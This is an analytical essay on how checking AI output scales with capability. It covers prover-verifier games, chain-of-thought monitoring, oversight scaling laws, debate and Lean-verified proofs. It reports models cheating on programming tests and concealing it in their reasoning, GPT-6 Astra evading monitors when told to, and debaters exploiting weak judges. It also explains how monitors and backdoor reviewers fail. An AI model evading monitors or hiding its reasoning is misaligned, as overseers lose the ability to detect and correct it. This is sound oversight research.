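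The restriction cost could be higher than this, because the 60% includes correct answers that a checker would reject, and a laboratory that used only accepted answers would lose those too. It could also be lower, because part of the tax may come from the training method. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was also learning to give wrong answers. A laboratory that insists on checking also couldn't use everything the 80% model produces, because people struggle to judge its solutions.

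### How weak can the verifier be?

If the cost of checkability grows with the capability gap, the game should work less well with a smaller verifier. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by keeping the prover the same and varying the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to train it. The verifiers ranged from one thousandth to about one sixtieth of the prover's compute, but their size made little difference to how the accuracy of either role changed during training.

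With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to follow. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The prover wrote at length about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid $385.

Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner's team suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. That would be a problem with training the two against each other, and wouldn't show that an equally able checker is worse at checking.

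The failure at 10⁻⁴ may be a sign of a limit on the capability gap. If the limit is real, a checker of fixed ability might perform about as well while the prover gets many times stronger, and then fail quite suddenly. The restriction cost would stay roughly level for a long time and then jump, whereas in the small model with a fixed limit it rises steadily once the system passes that limit.

But the experiment doesn't establish a limit. Kirchner's team mainly tuned how many of the verifier's examples came from each earlier round. They tuned this setting for the 10⁻³ verifier and reused it for the others, and they say they can't rule out that training with the smallest and largest verifiers would have succeeded with better settings. The main test with people also used only solutions from training with the 10⁻³ verifier.

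Because the prover never changed, we also can't tell whether the gap between prover and verifier was too wide or the smallest verifier was too weak to check school mathematics from any prover. Kim and Lee give a small reason to suspect the verifier was too weak. In a preliminary test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with a verifier of half a billion parameters. Although the verifier was only fourteen times smaller than the prover, the solutions became just slightly more readable. The comparison is loose because they used different models from Kirchner's team and measured size in parameters instead of compute. A clearer test would vary the size of both models and see whether training fails at a fixed ratio or at a fixed verifier size.

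Kirchner and colleagues also tested a variant of the game in which the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers ranged from 10⁻⁴ of the prover's compute to its full size, and with larger ones the prover reached a higher peak accuracy before it learned to exploit them. A narrower gap between prover and verifier therefore went with a smaller loss of accuracy, as the pessimists would expect. However, people did not get significantly better at judging these solutions from round to round, so the variant measures the accuracy lost in training a prover to convince a verifier, and perhaps not the accuracy lost in making its solutions readable.

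### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In the prover-verifier game, the prover has to find the answer and persuade the verifier in the same piece of text. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might make their estimate of the tax too high, because rough notes that help a model reach an answer may be useless to a reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without restrictions on how it writes, and training another to turn its notes into a readable solution.

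Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only to get answers right, then freeze it. A separate model, the translator, rewrites each solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Training also penalizes the faithful translator when it makes a wrong answer from the solver look more convincing than average, which discourages it from defending the solver's mistakes.

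On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the solver with its translator got 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary way, with a method similar to that of Kirchner's team, got only 22.3%. That is 34.7 percentage points below the solver alone, a 61% drop in accuracy.

A separate translator may remove the tax because the demand for readable text no longer affects how the solver reasons. The remaining cost is mainly that of training and running another model. This is affordable, and it might stay a fairly constant fraction of the total cost if readable solutions don't get longer much faster than the solver's own notes do.

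However, a translator that copies the solver's answer keeps the solver's accuracy even if its explanation is useless. The 56.9% therefore shows that translation didn't make the answers less accurate, but it doesn't show how many correct answers a weaker checker could now safely accept. Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and better structured during training, but they didn't test them on people.

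The paper also mentions another possible cause of the large tax in its experiment, which is that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof. With that chance, it might have scored well above 22.3% without a separate translator.

The solver and translator both started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is small and old by 2026 standards and got only 9.6% of the problems right before training. School mathematics suits translation unusually well, because every correct answer has a short derivation that an adult can follow. Training also needs an answer key, which nobody has for a new accelerator design or a plan for alignment research. Kirchner's team add that some knowledge, such as how to recognise a face, is hard to put into words. A solver that relies on such knowledge may produce no reasoning for its translator to translate.

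### Reasoning as evidence of intent

A translator's explanation shows why an answer is right, but not necessarily how the solver found it. Knowing why the answer is right is enough for a mathematics problem, but if the solver might be trying to mislead people, they also want to know the reasoning that led it to the answer.

Today's strongest language models usually write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and developers use other AI models to monitor it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. A monitor may detect cheating without being able to judge whether an honest plan is good, so a monitorable model doesn't necessarily produce checkable strategies. But monitoring gives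 a checker a better chance of catching a deceptive proposer.

OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations. In some, the researchers gave a model a hint and checked whether a monitor could tell that the hint had changed the answer. In others, a monitor had to work out which steps a model had taken, or whether the model had cheated on a programming task. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

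To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. Suppose a large model scores 60% on a test after a little written reasoning. A smaller model may also reach 60% if it writes much more, and it is then easier to monitor because more of its reasoning is written down. The smaller model needs more compute in total, and OpenAI calls the extra compute a monitorability tax. If the large model had used that extra compute to reason for longer, it would have been slightly more capable than the smaller model but less monitorable.

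This trade-off is manageable for routine work, though the researchers didn't count the time users spend waiting. It is harder to manage at the limit of what AI can do, because there may be no smaller model that matches the largest one at full effort. The evidence for the trade-off is also thin, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern.

Laboratories can limit some of the loss to the cases that need checking. The same researchers found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done made it easier to monitor, particularly when it had written little the first time. A laboratory could ask these questions only when something looks suspicious, much as Gooen suggests concentrating the safety tax on a few dangerous actions.

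### Does monitoring get harder as models improve?

At first the evidence was fairly reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that two of the company's large reinforcement-learning runs had done little harm to monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when they knew they were being monitored, which makes it hard for them to hide their intentions there. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of GPT-5.2, which was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted its mistake, and then used it four more times.

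In the March results, larger models with publicly available weights had more control over their reasoning than smaller ones. But according to The Decoder, reinforcement learning reduced that control more than tenfold, so further training seemed likely to offset the effect of size.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a less hopeful case. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that this control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

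Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty and left out evidence that monitors needed. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it can do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take humans.

The gap between Astra and its predecessor narrowed when Astra wrote more, so a laboratory could recover some monitorability by paying for longer reasoning. But in two of the tests, the gap remained even when both models wrote at length. In those tests, a change to the task had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a different justification that looked independent of the change.

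Monitors can also check a model's actions and final answers without reading its reasoning. Monitors limited in this way did better with Astra than with its predecessor, partly because Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced it. In one test, however, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors that saw everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor.

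When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may therefore be better behaved, but this is harder to confirm by reading its reasoning. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates software tools, which it says takes significant compute.

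One pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for general causes. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

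This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of checking becomes harder with capability. But the researchers measured what models can do without written reasoning and how well models can control their written reasoning, and they call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. They didn't measure how much accuracy or computing a developer would have to give up to keep reasoning monitorable. The results still suggest why that amount might grow. When a model no longer needs to write its reasoning down, leaving it out saves time and money, so a developer who insists on written reasoning gives up more.

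OpenAI found its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

Competition could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly so the model can compute more before it writes each word. OpenAI is fairly confident that this architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety experts worried more about the precedent, because other companies might go further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on a common standard.

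### Training models to be monitorable again

Developers may be able to recover some of what they lose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, developed a form of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning makes a difference to its output. For each prompt, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each with an output. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all of them:

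reward = (1 / length of output) × log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability)

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and close to zero after three other pieces of reasoning. The average of the four probabilities is about 0.2, so the ratio of 0.8 to the average is 4, and the reward is the logarithm of that ratio, about 1.4. If the model has already settled on its output without using the reasoning, the output has the same probability after every piece of reasoning, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, because otherwise it could earn the reward by inventing a private code.

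Anwar and colleagues first trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter reasoning, which makes it cheaper to run. An AI judge rated how complete and how readable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training raised it to about 3.66 but lost about a fifth of the savings from shorter reasoning. The table gives the results on three sets of questions.

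| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, so making the model more monitorable lengthened its text without making its answers worse. The tradeoff was worst in competition mathematics, where the model gave up more of its earlier reduction in text length and recovered less monitorability. Harder reasoning may need more text to stay readable, but the training used only science questions, so the mathematics was also less familiar. These figures come from a single model, so they can't show whether the tradeoff changes with capability.

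In another test, the same training made a model easier to monitor and better at writing working programs. Anwar and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that cheated on programming tests and concealed it in its reasoning. At first, a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating, and only 11.2% of the model's programs passed tests that it hadn't seen. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest work, and 48.6% of the programs passed the unseen tests. As in MONA's programming task, though, the starting point was artificial, because the researchers had trained the model to get past a monitor.

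## How quickly does checking fail as the capability gap widens?

Measuring how checking changes as the capability gap grows takes many proposers and checkers of different strengths. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games against each other, in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They call the checker the Guard and its opponent Houdini. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, to the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, and nearly all played both roles.

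### A line with two plateaus

As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then gave every model two more ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. These ratings predict results by the usual Elo formula:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

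As in chess, a Guard that is 400 points behind wins only 9.1% of the time.

Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a particular game, plotted against general ability, follows a sloping line with a plateau at each end. A model below some level of general ability can't play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises steadily until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which further ability doesn't help.

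They tested this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting at 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play the game. The weakest models often broke the rules, and the ratings of the middle group rose with general ability. The strongest models had all found the winning method, so their ratings levelled off.

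Once Guard and Houdini both reach their upper plateaus, widening the capability gap further does not make checking any worse. On the sloping part of their curves, a wider gap can make checking worse, depending on which side gains more from general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Which side gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the secret enemy among them | Guard |
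| Debate | A judge picks an answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault that another model may have hidden in a program | Houdini |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated AI company | Guard |

In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were barely harder to judge. This held on three of the four question sets, though the results on one of those three were noisy. On the fourth, general ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

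In Backdoor Code, checking didn't get harder over the range of models in the study. A given Guard caught working faults from strong and weak models about equally often. Houdini gains more from general ability than the Guard does, which makes this game look the most worrying, but that gain came from stronger models producing working faults more often, not from hiding them better. The rules count only missed faults against the Guard, so the win rate measures soundness but not completeness.

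### Chains of overseers

A developer can build a chain in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, rather than having its weakest trusted model oversee its strongest untrusted one directly. If the first check succeeds, the developer trusts the stronger model and uses it to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

More links make each step smaller, so each check is more likely to succeed. But every check has to succeed, and more links mean more chances to fail. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's ratings both as Guard and as Houdini, and that a Guard leads a Houdini of equal general ability by some fixed number of points. Then:

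chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 + 10^((gap / links − lead) / 400)]^(−links)

If the capability gap is 400 points and the Guard's lead is also 400, the two cancel out and a single link succeeds half the time. With two links, each Guard faces a system 200 points stronger, which leaves it a net lead of 200 points. Each check then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 57.7% of the time. Three links give 55.7% and four give 52.0%, so two links work best.

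If the Guard has no lead, a single check succeeds 9.1% of the time and a chain of two only 5.8%. Chains help when the game already favours the Guard. When it favours the Guard very strongly, the best chain has about one link for every 174 points, or about nine links for a gap of 1,500 points.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines from the four games to estimate how often the best chain would successfully oversee a target 400 points stronger than the first overseer. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they are lower for stronger targets. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post on the same study, puts the success rate close to zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

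These numbers are bad, but they are extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points stronger. The extrapolation looks especially doubtful in Backdoor Code. If stronger Houdinis win more often only because more of their faults work, their advantage should stop growing once nearly all of their faults work. In Debate, a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% would be hardly better than guessing if it were the result of a single debate, but in a chain of several debates it would mean that each judge did better than 51.7%.

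### How far below the frontier?

Suppose a developer has a frontier system 400 points above its Guard and decides to use only systems that the Guard can check with 90% success. These rates can give a rough estimate of how much weaker than the frontier system the permitted system has to be.

Backdoor Code is the simplest game to work with because, according to the blog post, it is the only one where the best chain doesn't get longer as the gap widens. We therefore treat its 10.0% as the result of a single check. By the Elo formula, a Guard that wins 10% of the time is 382 points behind in the game's own ratings, and one that wins 90% of the time is 382 points ahead. To raise the Guard's win rate from 10% to 90%, the permitted system must have a Houdini rating 763 points below the frontier system's.

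To convert this into general ability, we need the slope of the Houdini line, which is how many points the Houdini rating rises for each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues set the slope to 1 in most of their theory and also try 2 and 3. With a slope of 1, the permitted system has to be 763 points below the frontier, which puts it 363 points below the Guard that checks it. The table gives the permitted system's position relative to the Guard for all three slopes, and for a stricter developer who demands 99%.

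| Slope of the Houdini line | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 below the Guard | 780 below |
| 2 | 18 above | 190 below |
| 3 | 146 above | 7 above |

With a slope of 1, the Guard may approve no system worth using, because it is more capable than all the systems it may approve. With a slope of 3, the developer can use a system that is moderately stronger than the Guard but 254 points behind the frontier. On Chatbot Arena's scale, that gap means people would prefer the frontier system's answers about 81% of the time.

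The example assumes that the straight line continues beyond the models in the study, and that every permitted system is trying as hard as it can to get past the Guard. A developer with good evidence that its system isn't hostile might accept a smaller margin, but doing so would relax the restriction.

A 90% success rate is not a demanding standard either. If a developer faces the same risk repeatedly and one failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure falls below half after seven checks. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the time this takes as a control half-life. For comparison, they note that American regulators require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours in civil aviation.

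Whether the cost rises over time depends on whether the Guard improves too. If the Guard stays the same, so does the permitted system, and every point the frontier gains adds a point to the cost. If the Guard improves, the permitted system can gain as many points as the Guard does, multiplied by the ratio of the Guard line's slope to the Houdini line's slope. This ratio corresponds to the 0.8 in the small model where the checker's help only partly keeps up. If the Guard improved as fast as the frontier, the permitted system would fall further behind in Backdoor Code, where the ratio is below 1, and would catch up in Mafia and Wargames, where it is above 1.

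This calculation doesn't apply to debate. The debaters' ability hardly affects the verdict, so a developer that replaced its frontier system with a weaker one would lose performance without making the judge more reliable. It would do better to improve the judge.

These results come from small games and from a rating that partly measures how pleasant people find a model's answers, so the percentages shouldn't guide decisions about real systems. The dependence on relative slopes is more useful, because developers could measure those slopes for the kinds of checking they do.

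### Models that check their own answers

More encouraging evidence comes from models that grade their own work. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model write 128 answers to each question, grade them, and keep those with good grades. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 60% of all answers are right and 70% of the kept ones are, the gap is 10 percentage points. A positive gap means the model can recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them.

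A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point this way, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. For example, a model that goes from 60% to 70% gains 10 of a possible 40 points, so its relative gap is 25%.

On two sets of mathematics problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model, at least when the model graded each answer with a score and a written justification. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models gained nothing from grading their own work, though they solved some problems correctly.

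Self-grading gives a reason to doubt that checking always falls behind as AI improves, but it involves no capability gap, because the author and the grader are the same model and improve together. The model also isn't trying to fool itself, so its mistakes aren't designed to escape notice. And a grader can raise the average accuracy of 128 answers while still missing many errors. Such a grader would be useless to a laboratory deciding whether to approve one irreversible plan.

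Song and colleagues tested something closer to a weak checker by using different models as author and grader. The gap grew when they paired the same author with a stronger grader, and shrank when they paired the same grader with a stronger author. They attributed the decline to errors becoming harder to detect. When a smaller model graded a larger one, the answers it selected weren't always better than the rest. These results agree with the pessimists, but part of the decline may be due to measuring the gap in absolute terms. A stronger author makes fewer errors, so even a perfect grader would have less to correct.

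How much checking helped also depended on the type of question. On trivia, no Qwen2 model gained even one percentage point of accuracy from checking. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check its answer against. On four-by-four Sudoku, only the largest Qwen2 model improved, from 8.8% to 25.8%. The next largest, with 7 billion parameters, gained nothing. It is surprising that the smaller models didn't benefit, because a conventional program can check a completed grid almost instantly.

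A problem can be trivial to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular checker. Engels and colleagues would place the smaller models on the lower plateau. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes the same pattern in seven tournaments, each with the same four debaters and a different judge. Six of the judges ranked the debaters in the same order, while the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could hardly tell them apart. This suggests that judges need a minimum level of ability to rank debaters and that going far beyond it adds little, though agreement on the ranking doesn't show that the judges picked the right answers.

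### Debates with weaker judges

Researchers usually test whether debate helps a judge by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and may be told to defend the wrong one. In early experiments, the judge's disadvantage was often a lack of information, because the debaters could read a story or article that the judge could not.

Khan and colleagues (2024) had weaker judges evaluate arguments from stronger models. Debates between the stronger models helped the judges, whose verdicts became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, where a single model argues without an opponent, accuracy fell as the consultants got stronger, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. Whether a wider capability gap helped or hurt therefore depended on whether the stronger system had an opponent.

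Hiding the text from the judge probably made debate look more effective, because the debaters could supply facts that the judge couldn't otherwise learn. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on many kinds of task. When the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps to explain the difference. In its experiment, one model defended a solution to a programming-contest problem, another of the same size criticised it, and a judge decided whether the solution was correct. The first judge had 35 billion parameters, while each debater had 122 billion. A second judge, the same size as the debaters, then assessed the same transcripts.

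With the smaller judge, debate beat consultancy by 0.140 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. With the larger judge, the lead shrank to 0.033 because the larger judge did much better than the smaller one in consultancy, while debate scores changed by no more than 0.005. So with a critic's help, the smaller judge did about as well as one more than three times its size.

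That is the most encouraging result so far on whether help can make up for a capability gap. But the gap was modest, between two models of the same family, and the critic was as strong as the system it criticised. A laboratory with only one frontier system would need to trust a second copy of it to criticise the first.

Debate may also limit the damage when an AI misleads its judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. A consultant who argued for the truth improved their accuracy more than a debate did, but one who argued for a falsehood lowered it sharply. Debate gave smaller gains and smaller losses, and the protection was more noticeable for the weaker judge. A laboratory that can't tell in advance whether its AI is honest should probably prefer debate, despite the smaller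 gains.

The latest results are less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most settings, AI judges showed no improvement comparable to people's. Using up to seven AI judges didn't significantly improve the verdicts either.

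Developers would also like to use debate for training, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study found that training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another 2026 study found less reward hacking with debate than with a standard method that uses AI feedback. An experiment without training can fail to reveal this kind of exploitation, because the debaters have had no chance to learn a particular judge's mistakes.

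### Human judges

People did better than the AI judges in one respect, their gain in accuracy after a debate. Carro and colleagues asked participants which of two statements was true, showed them a debate, and asked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%).

The improvement is encouraging because the participants knew far less than the debaters. But their accuracy began below 50% because the study deliberately included many people who started with the wrong general belief about the topic, and it ended only moderately above chance. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote gave 65.3%. If the AI had been proposing accelerator designs, a checker this unreliable would have approved far too many bad ones and rejected far too many good ones.

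In everyday use, people also know which answer the AI prefers, and they usually expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew the model was usually but not always correct. Before talking to it, half of them read its arguments for both possible answers.

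The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones a checker is meant to catch. A laboratory that is more concerned about accepting bad strategies than about losing good ones might therefore still want the arguments.

In the second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The extra checking time, which a developer would count as part of the cost of restriction, produced some false confidence.

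Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the participants' success, which had seemed to show that people can oversee a model by questioning it, could have come from answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

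This method works as long as people know things the model doesn't. As models learn more, people have that advantage on fewer questions, and those who use the method end up accepting almost everything, which makes the measured cost of restriction misleadingly low.

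## Does the cost fall when machines do the checking?

A simple program can verify every step of a formal proof without requiring subject expertise, either built into the program or supplied by its user. Checking the proof therefore doesn't depend on people having knowledge that the model lacks.

Machine checking offers the best case for the cost of restriction falling as capability grows. The skill that lets an AI find a strategy should also help it prove that the strategy works, so a stronger system would write its proofs more easily while the checking program stayed the same. In the small model, where the checker can follow strategies up to a value h, the proposer's progress would raise h.

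### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even requires an exact definition of "even", for example that n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. Given a = k + k and b = m + m, the proof must supply k + m as the number that shows a + b is even, then use the rules for rearranging sums to show that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m).

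Lean turns all this into one long expression that records which rule each step uses. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step is allowed and that the result is the stated claim. If a mistake by the AI or in the rest of Lean produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. A much more capable AI might find proofs that no person would have found, but it has to write them with the same rules, so the kernel doesn't have to grow. It does take longer to check longer proofs.

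Lean has some loopholes. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap to fill in later, and authors can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a standard under which a formal proof succeeds only if it uses neither. A program can check for both. A mistake in the kernel would be more serious, because a deceptive AI could search for one. But the kernel is small enough that programmers have written independent versions of it, and a laboratory could require a proof to pass several of them.

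### What formal proof cost before AI

The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began developing an early language for computer-checked proofs in the 1960s, thought a formal text might be 10 or 20 times as long as careful ordinary mathematics, and observed that the ratio stayed constant as he got further into a book. Freek Wiedijk later named this ratio the de Bruijn factor and found values of around four, after compressing both texts so that long names wouldn't count. A constant factor would make the restriction cost level off as a fraction. But length understates the work, since people who formalised mathematics by hand used to allow about a week per textbook page.

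Proving software correct also took a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved correct in 2009. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof has about 200,000. Designing and writing the program took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could use. The seL4-specific part alone took five times as much work as the program. Klein's team estimated that a similar proof for another system would take six person-years, so part of the work was a one-off.

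Larger claims need disproportionately larger proofs, according to a 2015 study by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues. They examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate claims) from seL4 and two other large projects, and measured the size of each claim by the number of definitions it depends on. Proof length grew with the square of that number.

If a claim that rests on 100 definitions takes 1,000 lines to prove, one that rests on 1,000 definitions would take 100,000 lines. If AI made each line a hundred times cheaper, the larger claim would cost what the smaller one used to, but another tenfold increase in size would require another hundredfold drop in price to keep the cost the same. The cost of proving claims therefore falls only if the price per line falls faster than the square of their size grows. But people wrote all the proofs in the study, and an AI's proofs might scale differently.

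### How well AI systems write proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean leaves more of it to the model. On a related set of Dafny tasks, where the models only had to complete the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The tasks were small compared with seL4, and the models didn't have to work out what each program should do.

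Mathematics moved even faster in 2026. In February, OpenAI published informal proof attempts for ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, that experts had rejected one it had been confident about, and that several were still under review. In August, OpenAI released ten new results, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Employees had helped formalise them.

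In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. If an hour of each stage cost the same, formalising and verifying the solution added 19% to the cost of finding it. At a week per page, one person would have needed more than three years to formalise the 166-page manuscript.

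These are OpenAI's own figures and cover only one problem, which the company very much wanted to solve. An operating system also differs from a theorem, but the drop from 500% for seL4 to about 19% is large enough that the comparison is probably still informative.

### The 722 manuscripts

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released far more mathematics than it had formalised. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The same unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

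Reports differ on how much had a Lean proof because they count different things. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 manuscripts whose main result Lean has verified, or 22% of the total. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives about 42% of the main results. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 results. This fits the first count, since many manuscripts contain consequences or alternative proofs of a result in the same family.

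A laboratory that used only results with Lean proofs would therefore have gone without about 58% of the main results on the day of the release. This is one of the few real cases where the restriction cost can be estimated as a fraction, but the estimate is crude because it values every result equally and some of the missing results may be wrong. The cost should fall over time, because OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs. The laboratory would only have to wait for the missing results, unless some turned out to be too hard to formalise.

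Errors soon turned up in the unformalised results. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

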